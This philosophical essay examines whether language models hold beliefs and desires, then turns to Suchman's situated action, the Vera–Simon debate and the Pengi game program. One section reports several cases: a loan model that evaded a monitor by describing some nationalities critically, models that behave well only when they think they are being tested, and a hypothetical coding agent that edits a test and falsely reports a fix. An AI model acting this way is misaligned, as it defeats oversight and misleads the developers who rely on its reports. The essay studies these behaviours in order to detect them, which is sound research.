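One possible explanation for why language models seem to have minds is that the people who wrote their training text had them. Shevlin compares this explanation to the Surrealists' game in which each player adds to a drawing or sentence after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can be striking although nobody intended it. He thinks the comparison suits models trained only to predict text, which tend to drift from one voice to another, but not today's assistants. Developers have trained these assistants further to maintain one personality,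 and the assistants also search the web, use tools and work with other agents.

A steady personality is weaker evidence than Shevlin suggests, because further training could produce it without any intention behind it. His point about new information is stronger. A character in a finished novel cannot open a file and learn what it contains. If an agent reads an unfamiliar program, finds the faulty line and changes it, something in the system must keep track of what that program contains, whatever persona the agent adopts.

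### Stability across prompts

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents built on language models, including one whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The paper points out that on Dennett's view, and on any view that identifies beliefs with dispositions, how such an agent would act across many circumstances is what counts. One successful party is therefore not enough to show that the agent has beliefs or goals.

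Critics often use this requirement against language models. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the argument to the case of a student who does well on a tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would suspect that the student had memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails after a trivial change of wording, we should be less confident that it had the ability we credited it with.

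One reply is that a failure counts against an ability only if lacking that ability is the best explanation for the failure. Language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake looks more like a failure to see the letters than a failure to count them. People also make systematic errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. This reply works only when someone can identify the cause of the error and predict where else it should occur.

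Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to these models. They suggest two answers. Each conversation might be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Or the model might have a single hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it.

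We can test the second answer. If a model wants to please, it should agree both with a user who favours a policy and with one who opposes it, but its answer should not change when someone reverses the order of two irrelevant sentences. If its answers change in both cases, we need some other explanation.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how far a single belief can account for a model's answers to different questions. They used three kinds of case: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who might secretly be the werewolf, and social science experiments that might have come out either way. They asked for 16 outputs on each of 500 cases per field. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, with the terms stated in different ways.

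Three of these ways are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility. The prompt might contain an instruction to test the patient if the probability of disease, *p*, is above one third, a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient, or a bet that wins two units if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. The bet is worth taking when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which again means that *p* is above one third.

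Smolin and Wilder assumed that behind all the answers about one patient lies a single number *z*, the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. The chance that the model says yes to a decision with threshold τ is then given by

log odds(yes) = α + β × [log odds(*z*) − log odds(τ)],

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The number α measures a general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how closely the decisions follow the belief. The table shows what the formula predicts for a threshold of one third with α = 0 and two invented values of β.

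| Degree of belief *z* | Chance of yes if β = 4 | Chance of yes if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.80 | more than 99.9% | 74% |

Someone who knows *z* can predict nearly every decision at the higher value, but at the lower value the belief has a modest effect.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate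 when the researchers fitted the formula to two fields and two ways of stating the terms, then applied it to a third field and a third way of stating them.

These results are the best evidence so far against the claim that language models are too erratic to have beliefs. They also show that the claim was more accurate for weaker models, and that a model's contradictions do not always mean it lacks a belief. A model may give an event a probability of 60 per cent and then refuse a bet on it at two to one. If it consistently refuses such bets, both answers may come from the same *z*, which the model converts badly into bets.

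However, even a simple system could pass some of these tests. A medical formula that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly. The formula could not play Werewolf, so success in all three fields is stronger evidence of belief, just as an animal's having several ways of finding food is stronger evidence of a goal than a single reflex. The study also covers only choices that depend on a yes-or-no fact, and in many of its prompts the researchers told the model what to aim for, so it provides much better evidence about beliefs than about desires.

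### Asking models what they want

The evidence about desires is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder can refuse, leaving both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 made more generous offers as proposer after it had played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it was willing to accept less as responder after it had played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of strategic thinking in these results, but the results would fit equally well with a model that has no settled desires and whose choices depend on what it has just done.

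Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2025, repeatedly making models choose between two described outcomes and then looking for a utility function that fitted all the choices. No such function exists for a model that prefers a holiday to a car, a car to a piano, and a piano to a holiday, because those preferences can't be ranked consistently. The researchers found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better, and concluded that these models were developing value systems of their own.

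If a utility function fits a model's forced choices well, the choices are consistent with one another, but the model's other behavior may not depend on them. A model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has to name one, and a slight bias toward certain wording could make it name the same one every time. If the preference disappears when the experimenter adds "no preference" as an option or describes the same outcomes differently, the utility function was measuring a response to the question. The more important test is whether the utility function predicts what an agent does when it has tools, a task and a way to bring about one of the outcomes, and nobody is asking about its preferences.

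### Weights, conversation or character

Goldstein and Levinstein's chess player and poet raise the question of what has the beliefs. Frankish doubts that an abstract model, such as GPT-4, can have them, because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes that the believer is a copy of the model running on a server, but allows that each chat session might count as a separate agent. List makes a similar point about free will, which he says would belong to the whole system rather than the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person rather than a brain.

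Jonathan Birch had argued that a character cannot have a continuous mental life if several models take turns producing it, as commonly happens on services like ChatGPT. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the character's claim to beliefs and goals, replying that Birch is wrong to look for its mind inside a model. If we follow Dennett, a change of model matters only if it makes the character less predictable. A character who still remembers the user's plans and pursues the same aims after the change is as predictable as before, unlike one who suddenly loses interest in them.

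Experiments on role play can show how far a model takes on the beliefs of a character it plays. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 personas from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

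They then looked for signs of belief inside the model and in conversation. To look inside the model, they used a probe they had trained to tell true statements from false ones, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In conversation, they presented a false claim as something the model had said, then asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

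A written instruction to be Darwin made the model answer every question about its identity in character, but it changed the probe's readings little. The table gives results for three kinds of further training, all on Llama 3.3 70B. "Character training" here means a longer process in which the model also learns from its own descriptions of itself in character. The model in the last row had developed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad examples had made it behave badly in much wider areas. Its false statements were of a different kind, such as denials of historical atrocities.

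| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 answers, the model gave the right answers about its identity 98 per cent of the time, but in most cases it gave up its persona's beliefs at the first challenge. The belief in the aether therefore belongs to Darwin as the model plays him, not to the model itself. Character training makes it harder to separate the character's beliefs from the model's, because the model then usually defends the claims and draws conclusions from them.

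Even shallow role play had some effect on the models' internal states. Sturgeon and colleagues compared each persona's false beliefs with equally false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Under both prompting and the shorter training, the probe rated the persona's false beliefs as less false than the rejected statements for all 15 personas. The model evidently distinguished Darwin's errors from other errors, as an actor playing him would have to, without treating them as facts.

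Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, then continued the conversation from that point several separate times and compared the resulting beliefs. The model's beliefs changed appreciably as it reasoned, so two conversations with the same weights can end in different beliefs about the same patient.

If beliefs are patterns that help us predict behaviour, we need not attribute them all to the same owner. We can attribute the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun to the model, because it guides answers in almost any conversation. The belief that the bug is on line 40 belongs to the one run in which the agent read the file. When the model plays Darwin in a game, the belief in the aether belongs to that character, and it stops being useful for prediction when the user ends the game. We make mistakes when we attribute a belief to the wrong owner, for instance by treating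 a remark in one conversation as evidence of what the model will say to everybody.

### Looking for beliefs inside

In 2025 David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, a research programme that aims to describe what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that the door is shut or wanting it open. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of everything the system believed and wanted. If such a log were possible, we would not have to infer the coding agent's goal from its edits.

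Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't read such a log without studying behaviour first. In the usual method, researchers start with a list of what a belief does, find an internal state, and check it against the list. For belief they take a list from Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein, which has four items:

- the states are mostly accurate;
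- they fit together coherently;
- they work in the same way across different subjects;
- the system uses them in producing its output.

Probes have had trouble with several of these. One early probe for truth, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not detected truth in general. Researchers have since found internal directions that separate true from false statements more reliably, but it is still unclear what these directions represent. "True", "widely believed by experts" and "common knowledge" apply to mostly the same sentences, so a probe trained on examples of one may be detecting another. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be tracking coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

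Friedman and Duede's main objection concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent and argue on that basis in court, but she might not let him look after her children. Her acceptance is accurate if he is innocent, fits with the rest of her case, and guides what she says. To find out whether she also believes it, we would have to see what she does outside court, when other things are at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that we must likewise observe a language model in many settings, varying the evidence and the stakes, before we can tell which of its internal states should be called beliefs.

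Goldstein and Levinstein had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought internal evidence would eventually settle the matter more easily than behaviour, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but not inside a person. But researchers can see every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean. In the Othello model, for example, probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours", and the researchers had to think of the second pair themselves.

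The role-play experiments mostly support Friedman and Duede. A single sceptical question was usually enough to reveal, without a probe, that the model trained on 300 answers did not believe in the aether. But the table also contains a difference that the behavioural tests would have missed. Character training and emergent misalignment made models defend falsehoods about equally often, while the probe's reading shifted more than twice as far in the misaligned model. We need behavioural evidence to learn what a probe measures. Once we have some idea, we can use the probe to find differences that nobody has yet thought of a behavioural test for, and to work out where to look for one.

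### Whether a model is deceiving anyone

AI safety research depends on attributions of belief more than most fields do. To deceive someone strategically is to try to give them a false belief in order to achieve something, so calling a model strategically deceptive attributes beliefs and goals to it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this makes any deception detector hard to test, because the test needs examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest, and researchers often can't tell which label is right.

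Some misleading behaviour involves no strategy. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, because whining has worked before, and then play in the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would play differently against someone who could see her cards. Smith and colleagues want a detector for the poker player's kind of deception, and they would learn little from one that also responded to stick insects.

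They give the example of a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people without representing the monitor at all.

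We could tell these apart by changing what the model has reason to believe about the monitor. Suppose we tell the model in the prompt that nobody will check the summaries any more. A model that had been hiding its reasons might then mention nationality, while one that left it out only from habit would continue to do so. Continued omission wouldn't be proof of habit, though, since a model that suspected a trick would also leave nationality out. The same kind of experiment distinguished the mouse that wanted cheese from the one that stepped towards the smell.

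Role play causes a second difficulty. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, which makes it unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or only following an instruction to play a liar. The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. If a prompt contains a false report about a company and the model repeats it, contradicting what it says in other conversations, the model may be lying or may have believed the report.

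In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on "scheming" by AI systems. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and attributed human traits to the animals. They urged safety researchers not to repeat those mistakes.

Smith and colleagues agree that researchers have too often described reflexive behaviour as plotting, but they think safety research still needs the vocabulary of belief and intention. If a chatbot flatters its users, developers can measure the flattery from behaviour alone and train it away without deciding whether the chatbot means it. But a model that behaves well *because* it believes someone is testing it would pass the same measurements. If researchers attribute its good behaviour to that belief, they can predict that it will behave differently once it believes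 the test is over, which they couldn't predict from a record of its good behaviour alone.

Suppose the coding agent changes the test to expect the wrong answer, then tells the developer that it has fixed the bug. The report is false, but the agent may believe that the test was wrong, or it may have learned in training to report success whenever a test passes. To show that it is deceiving her, the developer needs evidence that it had information that the bug was still there, and that its report depends on what she is likely to find out. She could run it again from the same point and tell it, before it reports, that she will compare the test file with the original. If the agent then admits that it changed the test, and does so repeatedly, a fixed habit of reporting success no longer explains its behavior.

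## What the situated account denies, and the replies

Admirers and critics of Suchman have found at least three claims in the idea of situated action:

- Plans do not fully determine what people do.
- People do not act by manipulating symbols in their heads.
- Nobody can explain an action by studying only the person who performs it.

None of these implies the others. A chess program that keeps no plan between turns still manipulates symbols. Someone could also believe that two people make sense of a conversation jointly and that each does so by manipulating symbols.

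Suchman makes the claim about plans in a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a plan leaves the actor to settle some details on the spot, which even the engineers behind PLANEX1 took for granted. The strong version is that plans are not "the generative mechanism of action" at all. One of her arguments is against defining an intention as a plan that someone has begun to carry out. This definition doesn't easily cover intentions that people never act on, or a driver who brakes because a child has run into the road. The driver brakes intentionally, but we wouldn't normally say that she formed a plan first. If a theorist answers that she had a plan without being aware of it, we could say the same of any reflex. The example shows that people can act purposefully without a plan, but not that plans have no effect on the people who have them.

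Suchman comes closest to the claim about symbols in an example from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A man rushing out of his office doesn't think about whether the floor continues on the other side of the door. If someone asked him, he would say he had believed it did. Suchman doubts that this belief was part of his mental state before anyone asked. But doubting one kind of stored belief is a much weaker claim than denying that brains represent anything. She objected that researchers had put representations of the situation in place of the situation itself.

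Suchman makes the claim about individuals to explain how people understand one another. She borrows a case from the linguist John Gumperz, in which a secretary asks whether a colleague will be there for the next ten minutes, and the colleague tells her to take her break. Gumperz pointed out that a rule for interpreting such questions would be too narrow to cover other situations and too loose to predict this answer. The colleague relied on the time of day and the habits of the office, and the first secretary confirmed the interpretation by saying where she would be. In Suchman's view, behaviour gets its meaning from relations like these, between people and between people and their surroundings. A neuroscientist could accept this and still explain the movements one secretary makes when she speaks.

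### The exchange of 1993

In *Situated Action*, published in *Cognitive Science*, Vera and Simon (1993) attacked all three claims. Herbert Simon had spent decades with Allen Newell building programs to simulate human thought, and he and Alonso Vera took the situated view to mean that such programs could not explain everyday action.

Vera and Simon disputed an example in Suchman's 1987 book, in which a canoeist plans a route through rapids but, once in the water, effectively abandons the plan and relies on skill. They thought that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to set off. In their view, an expert's plan is a rough path that uses the main currents and avoids the obvious rocks. If a rock comes too close, the canoeist avoids it and then steers back to the path. A good plan also makes such emergencies rare. They noted that Suchman had conceded, on the same page, that the plan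 may determine where the canoeist starts.

A simple comparison supports Vera and Simon. If we give two equally skilled canoeists different plans, one for the left channel and one for the right, they will probably go down different sides of the river. The plan therefore causes part of what they do, although it doesn't determine when they lean or how hard they paddle. But Vera and Simon also count as a plan any strategy that chooses each action based on current information. By that definition, the navigator from Truk has a plan too, and the claim that people follow plans no longer contradicts much of what Suchman wrote.

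Vera and Simon mainly disputed the claim about symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something. It need not be a word, and nobody need be aware of it. When a practised driver reaches a bend, a pattern in her nervous system stands for "the road curves to the left" and triggers another that starts her arms turning the wheel. Both patterns are symbols by this definition, even though she notices neither.

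They supported this with a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a halfway house. No disc may ever sit on a smaller one. One way to solve it is to work out a list of goals and keep it in memory. Vera and Simon described a program that instead looks at the pegs before each move:

1. Find the largest disc that is not yet on the goal peg.
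2. If it can move there, move it.
3. If not, find the largest disc in its way and try to move that one to the peg where it won't be in the way. If something blocks that move too, repeat this step.
4. After any move, start again from the first step.

Suppose there are three discs on the left peg and the goal is to move them to the right peg. The large disc can't move because the medium one is on top of it. The medium disc should go to the middle peg, but the small one is on top of it, so the small disc goes to the right peg. The program then checks the discs again, and finishes in seven moves. If somebody puts a disc back while the program is running, it carries on from the new position. A program that worked only from its remembered goals would try an illegal move.

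The program does what advocates of situated action asked for, since it responds to the world as it finds it and stores neither a plan nor a model of the pegs. But it also has symbols, such as "largest disc in the way". Vera and Simon argued that Rodney Brooks's mobile robots and Pengi, a program that plays a video game, also use symbols, although their designers had presented them as doing without traditional symbolic representations. The puzzle program is good evidence that a system can act in a situated way and use symbols. It is equally good evidence for Suchman's claim about plans, because it reaches its goal without having worked out a sequence of moves. Human beginners at the puzzle often use some version of the looking strategy too, and they tend to move towards planning with practice.

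Vera and Simon agreed that nearly everything people know comes to them through other people, but they thought a model of an individual could take that knowledge as its starting point. They cited KEKADA, a program that simulates several months of experiments by the biochemist Hans Krebs. It starts with what Krebs knew and also takes in what he later looked up. A separate model could explain how he picked up his methods in Otto Warburg's laboratory. This approach works well for Krebs's experiments, because their results didn't depend on what he meant, but less well for the two secretaries, because the first one's question came to count as a request partly through the answer she got.

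Greeno and Moore (1993), in *Situativity and Symbols*, and Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, replied in the same issue. James Greeno had argued in 1989 that what people learn as formulas often fails to help them with real objects. In an example often used in this literature, someone needs three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. He measures half a cup, spreads it into a circle and cuts away a quarter, without multiplying the fractions to get three-eighths. Vera and Simon saw this as the old problem of why school learning transfers so badly, with no bearing on whether he used symbols.

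The longest reply came from William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems. In *Situated Action*, which shares its main title with the paper it answers, Clancey (1993) argued that the cottage cheese story shows someone solving a problem partly by handling the cheese. He denied that anyone had told it to show that people lack symbols. He also thought that Vera and Simon had misread Suchman, who was explaining how people make, read and interpret plans as part of what they are doing. He said they could see this only as a denial of planning because they assumed that hidden deliberation precedes every act.

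### Two meanings of "symbol"

Clancey's central charge was that Vera and Simon used "symbol" for two different kinds of thing. A shopping list is a symbol for the shopper, who reads it, wonders what "something for Sunday" meant, and crosses things out. Clancey called this a first-person representation. A biologist can treat a stretch of DNA as a code for some feature of an animal, but the animal never reads its DNA or takes it to mean anything, so the DNA is a symbol only in the third person, for the biologist. Clancey explained that when advocates of situated action say there are no symbols in the head, they mean first-person representations, like the shopping list.

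On this reading the two sides hardly contradict each other. Vera and Simon themselves cited DNA as an example of symbols without awareness, so by their definition the head is obviously full of symbols. Clancey objected that the definition covers vending machines, cats and people alike, and asked what it then explains. The objection is fair, because if nearly anything with inner states that vary with its surroundings and guide its behaviour is a symbol system, we learn little about how people think by calling them symbol systems.

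*Situated cognition*, a commentary on the debate, accepts that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated claims, but argues that they overlooked an important reading of them and that the whole dispute depends on old puzzles in philosophy and psychology. One old puzzle that fits is who reads the symbols, since a map in the head seems to need somebody in the head to look at it. Vera and Simon could answer by pointing to the puzzle program, whose rules run whenever their conditions match, without any part of the program having to understand the symbols. But that answer works only for third-person symbols and leaves open how the shopper understands his list.

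No observation is likely to settle whether people are symbol systems in the wide sense, because it is hard to think of an intelligent creature that would fail the test. Narrower questions are easier to settle. Vera and Simon mention that a chimpanzee carried to hidden food will later take the most direct route back to it, whatever route it was carried along the first time. An animal that responded only to what was in front of it couldn't do this, so the chimpanzee must retain something about where the food is. This refutes the claim that intelligent action never needs internal representations.

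Clancey also made a claim that neuroscientists could check. He expected the brain to assemble its patterns anew each time as part of whatever the person is doing, so researchers would not find fixed structures matching fixed meanings, except probably in the areas that handle language. Finding the same structure doing the same job in many unrelated activities would count against him. The probes that recovered the Othello board from a language model's internal activity illustrate such a search. They found third-person symbols, in Clancey's sense. To show that the model uses them, a researcher would have to alter one and check whether the model's next move changed accordingly.

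### Which circumstances matter

Vera and Simon also objected to the idea that we can understand behaviour only in its full real-world context. They called this "surely wrong", because no organism deals with the world in its full complexity. The canoeist attends to rocks and currents and ignores the colour of the bank. So anyone who says that action depends on the circumstances should say which ones. The answer "whichever ones the actor uses" would fit whatever happens, just as we can always find a desire to explain why a lectern stands still.

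Suchman's reason for not giving a list comes from an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students. He asked them to write down a short conversation on the left of a page, and on the right what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. He kept asking for more precision, but each explanation they wrote raised further things to explain, and eventually they gave up and told him the task was impossible. Suchman concluded that the speakers did not rely on a finished list of shared assumptions to understand each other, since the students were producing the list as they went along.

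Vera and Simon also answered this kind of argument, using the nursery rhyme about Old Mother Hubbard. She could see that her cupboard was bare without running through every food that wasn't in it. She only needed something to direct her attention to the right place. But a programmer who wants a machine to do the same has to decide beforehand what should attract its attention. Clancey gave the example of AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen. It could produce endless different pictures of people and trees, but never a crocodile, and Cohen had rewritten it four times in ten years. Programs that learn from examples have since made this limit much less severe, so AARON is weak evidence about machines in general.

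The best reply to the objection is that people show one another which circumstances count. The second secretary's answer showed that she had heard a request for a break, and if she had been wrong, the first would have corrected her. An analyst studying the conversation can use the same evidence, and so can't choose the relevant circumstances to suit the theory.

This only explains single cases after they have happened, but studies of conversation have also produced general rules. In the 1970s the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described how people take turns. Whenever a speaker reaches a point where the turn could end, three rules apply in order. If the speaker has picked someone, for instance by asking her a question, that person talks next. Otherwise whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on. The rules don't mention any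 topic or setting, yet they have consequences we can check. People should mostly start talking at points where a turn could end, and they should attribute a silence after a question to the person who was asked.

Vera and Simon report a study by Jill Larkin of people making coffee. Of the 100 errors she observed, 70 happened because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. Larkin modelled the task with a symbolic program, so the result doesn't favour either side. But a theory of situated action ought to predict this sort of result, because people who rely on their surroundings to keep track of a task will go wrong where the surroundings don't show its state. Such a theory can predict where people are likely to go wrong and why, but rarely what one person will do next, which is what the intentional stance is for.

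### Whether Suchman and Dennett disagree

Suchman's chapter on interactive artefacts cites Dennett's essay on intentional systems approvingly. She asked why people talk about computers as if they had purposes. Part of her answer, which she shares with Dennett, is that computers are so complex and opaque that it is easier to assume the design is rational and then rely on everyday psychology. She doesn't deny that this helps people anticipate what a computer will do. But she adds that people also see a computer as more like a person when its behaviour surprises them, since we tend to think of anything fully specified as less than human. For Dennett, surprises ought to count against attributing purposes to a computer, but Suchman was describing what leads people to attribute them, whether or not they are justified in doing so.

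The two accounts arguably agree. Neither requires a plan or a sentence in the head. Dennett could say that the man dashing out of his office believes the floor is there, because attributing that belief helps to predict that he won't stop to test it, without supposing that the man had the thought beforehand. The accounts also make much the same use of the fact that people can do one thing in many ways. Suchman discusses an example from the computer scientist James Allen, who noted that turning on a light may involve flipping a switch, tightening a bulb or, in an old house, hitting the wall. She concluded that we can't tell from the intention how the action will go. Dennett used the many ways of ordering 500 shares to argue that the intention picks out a real pattern, but he never expected it to predict the details, so he could accept her conclusion too.

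Clancey's view is closer still to Dennett's. He thought that models built from beliefs, goals and strategies describe patterns in an agent's behaviour in its environment. He thought it was a mistake to look for the same beliefs and strategies at work inside the brain, an objection Dennett could also have made to Fodor.

The argument that the two accounts disagree starts with Dennett's assumption that the agent is rational. Suchman thought that rationality "anticipates action before the fact, and reconstructs it afterwards" but does not direct it. This would be a serious criticism if Dennett's observer only explained actions afterwards, but the observer has to predict them beforehand, and a prediction that could have failed is not a reconstruction.

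A remark that Suchman takes from Garfinkel is a stronger objection to the intentional stance. People often don't know what they want until they come across it, and then say they had wanted it all along. Someone wanders round a market and comes home with a lamp. An observer who thought that morning that she wanted a lamp would have been wrong, although by evening she may say so herself. Dennett's procedure needs a desire to attribute before the action, and she had only a vague one, perhaps for something nice for the flat. The observer could use it to rule out some purchases, but not to predict the lamp. The more an activity is like this, the less the stance helps us predict, and the more we learn from watching how she and the stallholder arrive at the lamp together.

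The two accounts also describe different things. Dennett usually describes one agent at a time. He can describe two agents by attributing to each beliefs about the other, but Suchman criticised planning researchers for doing much the same when they started with a single agent and added other people as further conditions in its environment. Clancey quotes the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who observed that a group can develop in a direction that none of its members has in mind. This limits descriptions of the members one by one, but it limits the intentional stance less, since an observer may treat the whole group as an agent if that predicts what it does.

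### A mishap at the copier

An invented example shows how these differences matter in practice. Two people want to copy a two-page article on a copier with the kind of help system Suchman studied. The display shows an instruction to lay the page face down on the glass and press Start. They do this, and a copy comes out. The program's plan contains the same step for each page, so the display shows the same instruction again. The users think something must have gone wrong and copy page one a second time. The program registers another press of Start, and the display shows a message that the job is complete.

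Someone taking the intentional stance can predict that the users will make a second copy of page one, because they want the article and believe their first attempt failed. Dennett requires a history for a false belief like this, and that history comes from how people talk to each other. When a person repeats an instruction, it is usually because the listener didn't carry it out properly. An observer who didn't know this would expect the users to turn the page. So the prediction depends on a fact about interaction, of the kind that Suchman's approach aims to find.

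Her approach also explains why nobody noticed the mistake. The users could see the page on the glass, but the program registered only the button press. The press was the same for the right action and the wrong one, so the program continued as planned. A list of the users' beliefs would not reveal this, because it depends on what the users and the program each had access to. But it is hard to describe the mishap without saying that the users *thought* they had made an error, so the analysis of interaction needs some attributions of belief, even if it does not need a plan in the users' heads.

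The designers had built a crude version of the intentional stance into the copier's program, which treats a press of Start as a sign that the users have done the next thing a sensible person would do. This approach can work. Suchman describes WEST, a program by Richard Burton and John Seely Brown that coached children in an arithmetic game. It compared each of a child's moves with the one an expert would have made from the same position, and after several moves that missed the same skill it might offer advice, though never on two turns in a row. She thought it met its aims impressively well. The children made every move on the keyboard and the program kept the board, so it had all the evidence it needed. The copier's program had no information about what lay on the glass, which was the fact it needed.

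The two approaches do differ in how they treat what the users say afterwards. Suppose somebody asks the users why they copied page one twice, and one answers that they wanted a clearer copy. Dennett's observer would treat this as a rival attribution and test it by checking whether they compared the two copies and kept the better one, as people who want a clearer copy usually do. Suchman would be more interested in how the answer makes a minute of confusion look like a sensible decision, and in what the questioner did to invite it.

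## Agents that improvise and agents that keep commitments

The copier's program moved to the next step of its plan whenever somebody pressed Start, no matter what was on the glass. In the 1980s, AI researchers tried two ways of building agents that would avoid this failure. Some gave up plans and had the agent choose each action from what its sensors registered at that moment. Others kept plans but left them incomplete, and gave the agent rules about when to reconsider them.

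### A penguin, some bees and a lot of ice

Philip Agre and David Chapman, then graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the first approach. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees try to sting it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick an ice cube, which then slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The bees tend to move towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds. If a player makes a detailed plan to get behind a particular cube and kick it at a bee, the bee has usually moved away by the time the penguin gets there.

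A conventional planning program would give every object a name, such as BEE-34, and keep a model of where they all were. Pengi instead identifies things by their relation to the player and their part in what the player is doing, such as "the bee I am attacking" or "the bee on the other side of this ice cube next to me". Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this deictic representation. If Pengi attacks one bee and then another, the same wiring deals with both, because each in turn is "the bee I am attacking". On a board with 10 bees and 50 ice cubes, a program with a name for each object has 500 pairs of bee and cube that might be in line, while Pengi only has to check the few that matter to its next move.

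This way of representing things has a drawback, which Agre illustrates with a mistake of his own. He was reading a newspaper at an outdoor café when a breeze picked up, so he put his coffee mug on the paper. Later he lifted the mug to drink, and the paper began to blow away. He had not connected "the cup I am drinking from" with "the weight on my newspaper", though they were the same object.

Pengi has two main parts, a visual system and a central system. The visual system can place a few markers on the board and run checks on them, such as whether anything lies between two marked points. The central system is a circuit whose output depends only on its current input, so it stores nothing. Many times a second it receives the results of the visual system's checks and outputs a joystick position, a decision whether to kick, and the next checks to run. The program as a whole still has a little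 memory, because the markers stay in place from one moment to the next and the circuit also receives the previous moment's results.

Its best trick is to move an ice cube into line with a bee and then kick it at the bee:

1. No cube is in line with the bee. The visual system finds that one cube, if kicked to the right, would stop against a second cube directly above the bee.
2. The penguin goes to the left side of the first cube and kicks it.
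3. The cube stops above the bee. The penguin goes to the top of it.
4. The penguin kicks the cube down at the bee.

A planning program could write down the same sequence and carry it out, making the last kick because it had reached the last step on its list. Pengi makes that kick because the penguin is next to a cube, a bee is in line with the cube and nothing is in the way. It would do the same if another bee had happened to kick the cube there.

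In a game where nothing goes wrong, a spectator can't tell these two programs apart, and can predict both by supposing that the penguin wants to hit the bee. To see the difference, somebody has to change the board halfway through, for instance by putting a second bee within easy reach. Pengi may go for the new bee at once. The planning program will keep following its list unless its programmer made it check for better opportunities.

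Loops can also appear in behaviour without being written in the program. Spector's teaching notes, *Situated Activity*, give two rules for the penguin: when something chases you, run away, and when you run into a wall, kick through it. A penguin that follows them will alternate between running and kicking for as long as the bee keeps coming, although neither rule mentions repetition.

Agre judged the program slightly better at the game than he was. It won from time to time, but did silly things in situations that he and Chapman had not wired it for. He wrote that one could call the circuit itself a plan, but only by using the word so broadly that it is almost useless. This is fair for the penguin's four moves, because nothing in the circuit puts them in order. But the two programmers had foreseen the trick and designed the circuit to produce it, so they had already done much of the thinking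 ahead that a planning program would do during the game.

### Robots built in layers

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, was building physical robots on similar principles. Agre grouped Brooks's 1986 work with his own as work that does without plans and treats constant interaction with the surroundings as central.

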